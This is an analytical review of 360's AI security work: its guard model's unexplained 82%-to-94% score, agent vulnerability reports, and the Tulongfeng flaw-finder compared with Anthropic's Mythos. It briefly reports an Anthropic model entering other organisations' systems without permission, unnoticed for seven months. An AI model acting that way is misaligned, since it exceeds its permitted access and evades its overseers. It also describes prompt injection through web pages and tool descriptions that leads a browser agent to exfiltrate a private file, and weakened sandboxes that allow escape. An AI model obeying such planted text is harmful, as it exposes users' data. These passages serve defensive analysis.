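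360's chief scientist, Pan Jianfeng, partly conceded this in a June 2026 talk, reported in 紫牛新闻's *大模型出现幻觉怎么办?* (2026). He said that AI agents have a "native uncertainty" that no patch can remove, because it is also the source of their ability to handle open-ended tasks. He proposed managing it at three points. One model screens requests for malicious intent. Another, which 360 calls a "world cognition model", holds structured knowledge about the task and constrains the language model's reasoning. Each agent also runs in a sandbox that monitors its behaviour and can undo its actions.

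The sandbox is the most reassuring part of this plan because it doesn't depend on a model recognizing an attack. Even if both models fail, the agent can reach only what the sandbox allows, although the Dify case showed that sandboxes have flaws too.

### From 82% to 94%

Pan said in his talk that the intent-screening model raised the "safety level" (安全水位, literally "safety water level") of the Chinese reasoning model DeepSeek R1 and other mainstream models from 82% to 94%. This is the only figure 360 has offered for how well its approach works.

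Presumably, the models handled 82% of malicious requests safely on their own and 94% with 360's help. If so, failures fell from 18% to 6%, a reduction of two-thirds. That would be useful, but it wouldn't stop a persistent attacker. If each attempt had an independent 6% chance of success, an attacker would need 12 attempts for a better-than-even chance of getting through, up from 4.

Even this reading is a guess, because 360 didn't define the score. It also didn't disclose:

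- which requests it used, how many there were, and whether the attackers knew about the guard
- whether 82% and 94% are averages or the results for DeepSeek R1 alone
- how often the guard blocked harmless requests
- whether anyone outside 360 ran or checked the test.

The rate of false alarms matters most, since a guard that refused every request would score 100% and be useless. The choice of test requests is the next most important. 360 keeps collecting malicious examples and retraining the guard on them, so if the test requests resembled those examples, the score would overstate how well the guard handles new attacks. R1 was also well over a year old by then, so the score may not apply to newer models.

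Chinese researchers publish tests with more detail than this. *M3-SafetyBench*, by Yang, Cheng and colleagues, sets out a benchmark for Chinese-language models that separates content safety from functional safety and covers both general use and education. Readers can dispute those choices because the paper states them.

### The 2026 evaluation report

In September 2026, 360's AI Security Lab published a report on how to test large models. According to 雷, the lab argued that besides measuring a model's abilities, testers should check whether its training data came from legitimate sources, whether users can prompt it to exceed its permissions, and whether its operator can stop and trace an incident. A hospital's model needs different tests from a bank's. Operators should test again after each fix and keep monitoring, because adding a new document collection or tool can make a safe system unsafe.

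This is sensible advice, and it covers much more than the software flaws in the 2024 report. But 雷's account gives no scores and doesn't name any model that 360 tested. The report apparently explains how to test models but not how well Zhinao would do.

雷 also describes 360's product, 大模型卫士, as an "examiner" that looks for risks before a model goes into use and a "gatekeeper" that blocks attacks afterwards. 360 would therefore design the tests, judge the results and sell protection against the risks it finds.

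### The case for a company that does both

The risks in the white paper closely match the products 360 sells. 环球网's account of the launch mentions traditional security, content security, application security and "future security". Two months earlier, 360 had described 大模型卫士 as four agents combined, covering content, AI agents, software flaws and risk assessment. Only "future security" has no obvious matching product, and neither did the long-term risk in Zhou's 2023 talk.

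A company should build products for the problems it thinks are important, so a match like this isn't suspicious in itself. 环球网's article makes the stronger claim that 360 is unique in combining a deep understanding of AI with practice in attack and defence. It argues that traditional security companies lack the first and model developers lack the second. Hu was slightly more modest and called 360 one of the few companies with a mature solution.

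This view has some merit. The PandasAI flaw is hard to understand without knowing both how a model writes a query and what a database will do with it. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute, supports the general point in *人工智能安全治理蓝皮书* (2026), which describes AI security as harder to test than traditional security and its defences as still exploratory.

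But one company doesn't need to have both kinds of expertise. A model developer can hire a security company, and 360's researchers wrote their survey of AI software flaws with a university. 360 isn't unique either. In the China Unicom report, Baidu, which also develops large models, presents its own security system, including a model that reviews text and images for harmful content. The security company Qi An Xin has a product with the same name as 360's, 大模型卫士.

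360 made its best argument on 14 September 2026, after several leading American developers had called for a worldwide slowdown in frontier AI. According to TMTPost's *全球AI大厂呼吁前沿模型“限速*, 360 replied that a slowdown would only gain time and that safety can't depend on developers reviewing themselves. It called for independent third-party testing. TMTPost mentions a supporting case in which an Anthropic model entered other organisations' systems without permission and the company's own checks missed it for seven months.

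360 is right that developers can overlook their own failures, and it has the skills to test other companies' models. But in the same statement, it promoted its own tools for the job, including one it credits with finding more than 10,000 AI-related flaws. A tester that also sells protection earns more when it finds problems, and 360 competes with some of the developers it would be testing. By its own argument, 360 also shouldn't judge its own model, Zhinao. An outside test of Zhinao with published results would support 360's proposal most convincingly, but 360 didn't announce one.

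### How a model developer divides the problem

*Large Model Safety and Practice from Multiple Perspectives* (Wang, Zhang and Zhang, 2024) proposes building benchmarks to measure safety, training the model to follow human values, and adding a safety system to the online service. Only the safety system closely resembles 360's guard. Value alignment, the part that changes the model itself, hardly appears in what 360 has published about its approach since 2023.

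All three authors work at Zhipu AI, which develops large models, so this is also a vendor's view. A developer can change its model's behaviour through training, so it naturally emphasises training. 360 sells protection to companies that mostly use other people's models, so it concentrates on protections it can add from outside the model. Neither approach covers everything. Better training wouldn't have fixed the llama.cpp server, and a guard doesn't protect someone who downloads Zhinao and runs it without one.

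*Risk Analysis and Response Strategies of Large Language Models for Security Governance* (Jia, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) separates risks that arise inside a model from those that arise in its use. People and AI analyse real incidents together, and the paper then grades each type of risk as high, medium or low by a published method. Other researchers can check the grades by applying that method to the same incidents, but they can't check 360's 94% figure this way.

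## How the reports were received and followed up

The vulnerability report seems to have drawn little public response in China. Chinese outlets often cover 360's work on AI security, but much of this coverage repeats the company's own text. The industry ranking that 360 promotes is about a product rather than the report, and the closest academic study has 360 researchers among its authors. The company's own later work provides much more information and fills some of the gaps in the 2024 report.

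### Press coverage and a misattributed number

The white paper's launch drew press coverage, but the release of the 2024 report seems to have drawn none. The report's PDF is undated, which makes it hard to match with news stories, so some coverage may exist.

财经网 labelled its June 2026 article on 360's bug-finding research as corporate publicity (企业宣传资讯) in a notice below the text, and told readers to check the contents themselves. Few outlets print such a notice, but the wording of their articles can also reveal that the text is publicity. Three articles about Tulongfeng (图龙锋), 360's AI system for finding software flaws, appeared within a week: 人民邮电报's *中国信通院发布AI漏洞挖掘能力标尺，360图龙锋全国首个通过评估* (2026), 财经网's *刷新世界纪录！360图龙锋以99.4%漏洞挖掘成功率登顶CyberGym* (2026) and 徐's *以AI技术赋能全球漏洞治理，360图龙锋入选世界互联网大会实践案例* (2026). All three use almost identical Chinese to describe how the system builds "vulnerability data,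 expert experience and security tools" into its analysis. 环球网 also ran a piece under the same headline as 徐's on the same day. The facts in these articles may well be right, but a figure that appears in all of them probably comes from a single source, 360.

The newspaper IT Times cited 360's white paper for a count of 281 vulnerabilities, but the count came from a public test of Chinese models in 2025 and is separate from the flaws 360 found in its own audits. In that test, 177 of the 281 flaws, or 63%, were specific to large models, whereas almost all the flaws in 360's 2024 table are familiar kinds of software defects. This is probably because the two efforts looked in different places, since 360 was reading the source code of open-source tools.

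### What the industry ranking judged

In March 2024, 环球网 reported that the consultancy CCID had ranked the 360 Security Model first in its 2023 report on AI models for cybersecurity. CCID compared eight Chinese vendors, including Qi An Xin and NSFOCUS, on their technology, model capabilities and potential customer uses. The article doesn't include scores or CCID's weighting of the three criteria.

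This was a judgement of a security product, made months before the vulnerability report came out, and has no bearing on whether Zhinao is safe. It also doesn't indirectly support the report, even though 360 used the Security Model to read code for it. The abilities that 环球网 lists are those of a security operations team, such as judging alerts and tracing attackers, and don't include finding flaws in source code.

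Qi An Xin, a competitor and so not a neutral judge either, was less enthusiastic about the market in 2025. It wrote that most such products address only particular problems.

### A study of 529 flaws

The closest thing to an academic check on the report is a survey that 360's AI Security Lab wrote with Huazhong University of Science and Technology in February 2025. Wang and colleagues collected 529 previously reported vulnerabilities in 75 well-known projects, covering 13 stages in the life of a language model and its applications. They classified the causes and examined whether developers had fixed the vulnerabilities.

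Of the flaws, 50.3% were in the application layer and 42.7% in the model layer. "Model layer" seems to mean the software for building and running models, so it is closer to what 360 calls the framework layer. The most common cause, at 45.7%, was poor control of resources such as files and memory. Another 25.1% came from failing to make untrusted input harmless, the fault behind SQL injection. Fixes existed for 56.7% of the flaws, but roughly 24 of those 300 fixes (8%) didn't work.

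These results agree with the 2024 report that ordinary software faults are common in AI projects and that a flaw developers believe they have fixed can come back, as 360 found with the crashes in TensorFlow and Paddle. But the study doesn't test the report's claims. Wang and colleagues never mention the report or list 360 among their data sources, and counting known flaws can't establish that "almost all" frameworks lack a good policy for distributed work. The count also depends on how many researchers examine a project, so a popular project will have more flaws on record than a neglected one.

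It remains unclear whether researchers outside the company have made any use of the report.

### The 2025 report on agents

360's Vulnerability Research Institute and Tsinghua University's computer science department wrote the most direct sequel, *智能体安全实践报告* (2025), on the security of AI agents. It names its 12 contributors and lists 21 flaws in 17 open-source projects. Nineteen of the flaws (90%) have CVE numbers, compared with 66% in the 2024 table. Eleven let an attacker read or write files that should be out of reach, so the basic faults are again long-known types. The report's larger contribution is its account of how agents expose those faults to attackers.

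**Local services.** Developers often run agent software as a small web server on their own computer, without a password. The browser attack that 360 described in the Ray dispute can also work against these servers. In an example from 360's own research, PySpur, a tool for designing agent workflows, had a flaw that let a few requests run code, so a developer could lose control of the computer by opening a malicious web page. Browser rules stop the page from reading PySpur's reply but not from sending the requests, which are enough to run the code.

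Google's Agent Development Kit had a related weakness. Its server accepted connections from other machines on the network, and users couldn't change this without editing the source code. The researchers also discuss risky designs like this one that may not be complete vulnerabilities, so the kit isn't in the table.

An agent's own tools can be a source of prompt injection. The Model Context Protocol, which Anthropic introduced in late 2024, is a standard for connecting models to tools. Each tool has a description that the model reads, and a malicious supplier can hide instructions in it. Google's Agent2Agent protocol, which lets agents pass tasks to one another, has the same problem with agents' descriptions of themselves.

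The report's best example is Browser Use, which lets a model operate a web browser. The software copied text from web pages into the model's input without filtering it. In tests, the researchers found that instructions planted in a page could make the agent open a private file on the user's device, store the contents in its memory, go to the attacker's website and submit them through a form. A comment or an email can carry the instructions, so the attacker doesn't need to own the page the agent visits.

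In 2024, 360 predicted that attackers would combine an application's "capability primitives" instead of breaking its code, but it had no example. This attack is one, because opening a file, remembering text and filling in a form are all things a browser agent is supposed to do. The researchers showed that the attack was possible, but they don't give a success rate or name the model they used, so it's hard to know how often it would work.

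**Badly configured sandboxes.** The agent report is more useful here than the 2024 report was on Dify, because it traces two weaknesses to particular choices. In both projects, the developers chose a respectable sandbox and then weakened it. OpenManus, a general-purpose agent, started a container with safe default settings but then opened a command line inside it with full privileges, which made an escape much easier. OpenHands, a platform for AI software development, ran the model's code in one container and its own server in another. The code's container could freely contact the server, whose container could control the whole container system, so an attacker who started in the code's container might escape in stages.

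The report then recommends accepting only local connections by default, requiring a login, checking the model's output before acting on it, and giving an agent only the permissions its task needs. These measures are mostly free to adopt, which makes the report less of a sales document than the white paper.

360 appears to have applied some of this caution itself. Zhou said in June 2026 that the company had left OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent, out of its workplace platform, as 王 reported in *当漏洞正被AI重新定价 360想打造中国版Mythos*. He cited uncertain security boundaries and the cost of running it.

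### From 40 flaws to 15,000

For the 2024 report, a model analysed code and people then looked for the flaws. Tulongfeng, which Zhou launched on 24 June 2026, is meant to automate the whole process. A group of agents works out how someone might attack a program, picks the riskiest parts and follows data from file to file. The system then builds a sandbox, writes attack code and tests it.

360's published count has grown very quickly:

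| 2026 | Flaws claimed | Outside confirmation reported |
|---|---|---|
| April | Nearly 1,000 | More than 50 high-risk flaws, by national databases and software makers |
| June | 3,432 | 105 flaws, by regulators |
| October | More than 15,000 | No new total |

The April figures come from 古 (2026), in *360发现全球高危漏洞 漏洞挖掘智能体首次披露*. The June figures come from 财经网, and the October figure comes from 人民邮电报, which attributes it to 360.

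As of June, regulators had confirmed about 3% of the total. They may not have reviewed the rest yet, and 360 may not have submitted them all, so the unconfirmed findings aren't necessarily false alarms. 360 also describes every Tulongfeng finding as "confirmed" rather than "suspected", but by this it means that its own system reproduced the attack. Outlets also disagree about the severity of the 105. CBINEWS's *360发布AI漏洞挖掘工具，周鸿祎称超过Anthropic Mythos* (2026) describes all of them as high-risk, while *让Agent挖漏洞* (李, 2026) applies that label only to several of the system's finds. 财经网 gives no severity.

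The most convincing individual results are two flaws in Microsoft's software. According to 古, the system found a Windows flaw that had gone unnoticed for nearly five years and an Office flaw that had lasted eight, and Microsoft's security team thanked 360. The Office flaw received the highest severity rating because opening an ordinary document could give an attacker control of the computer. These two cases are stronger evidence than several thousand unnamed ones, because a software maker has little reason to thank a company for reporting a flaw that doesn't exist.

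Tulongfeng also continues the 2024 report's work on AI software. 财经网 reported that an audit of OpenClaw and ten products derived from it found 23 flaws, 12 of them rated high-risk or worse. 360 warns that derived products inherit the original's flaws, which is a good reason to audit widely used frameworks first. By November, 360's list of affected products included two leading AI programming tools, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, according to 徐.

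### The comparison with Mythos

Zhou presented Tulongfeng as China's answer to Mythos, the Anthropic model that had alarmed the security industry in April by finding flaws that experts had missed for decades. He said that Tulongfeng matched Mythos at finding vulnerabilities and surpassed it in some respects.

Zhou's evidence for the claim of equal ability was weak. 李 reports that he based it on Tulongfeng's coverage of the three main types of flaw. That shows range, but a much weaker system could also find easy examples of each type. Zhou conceded that Chinese models were still 20% to 30% behind in underlying ability, but argued that good agent software can make up the difference. He gave the hypothetical example of software turning an 80-point model into a 90-point one.

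The totals available at the time don't suggest the two systems were equal either. According to 李, Mythos Preview had found more than 10,000 flaws by May, all rated high or critical. Tulongfeng's 3,432 flaws included every level of severity. The comparison is rough because more than 200 organisations were using Mythos through an Anthropic-led alliance and nobody had run the two systems on the same code. 李 also notes that 360's approach finds fewer flaws than a blanket search because it tests each one.

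Some reporters were cautious. Ofonagoro (2026) noted in *Chinese Cyber Firm Claims New AI Tool Rivals Anthropic's Mythos* that overseas access and verification were unclear. CBINEWS put Zhou's claim in its headline but ended by noting that such systems still had to be proven in real attack and defence.

In October 360 produced stronger evidence, a score of 99.4% on CyberGym, a public benchmark with 1,507 tasks. 财经网 reported three runs, all between 99.27% and 99.47%, and described the result as a world record on a leaderboard that included systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The article's headline misleadingly calls this a success rate for finding vulnerabilities. CyberGym measures whether a system can reproduce known vulnerabilities, as the rival vendor NSFOCUS explained when it announced its own score of 95.02%. 360 needs this skill to test its finds, but triggering a bug is easier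 when someone has already established that it exists. A model's training data may also have included descriptions of the old flaws. 360 failed only about nine tasks, so the benchmark has little room left to separate the best systems.

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology ran a test closer to the actual work of finding flaws, with 12 requirements covering the variety of software a system can examine, the complexity of the task, the degree of automation and the accuracy of the findings. 人民邮电报 reported that Tulongfeng was the first product to pass and that the academy found its results could be verified and reproduced. This is the best outside support for 360's method so far, but a pass doesn't show how the product compares with Mythos, and the article doesn't give the number of flaws Tulongfeng found or missed in the test.
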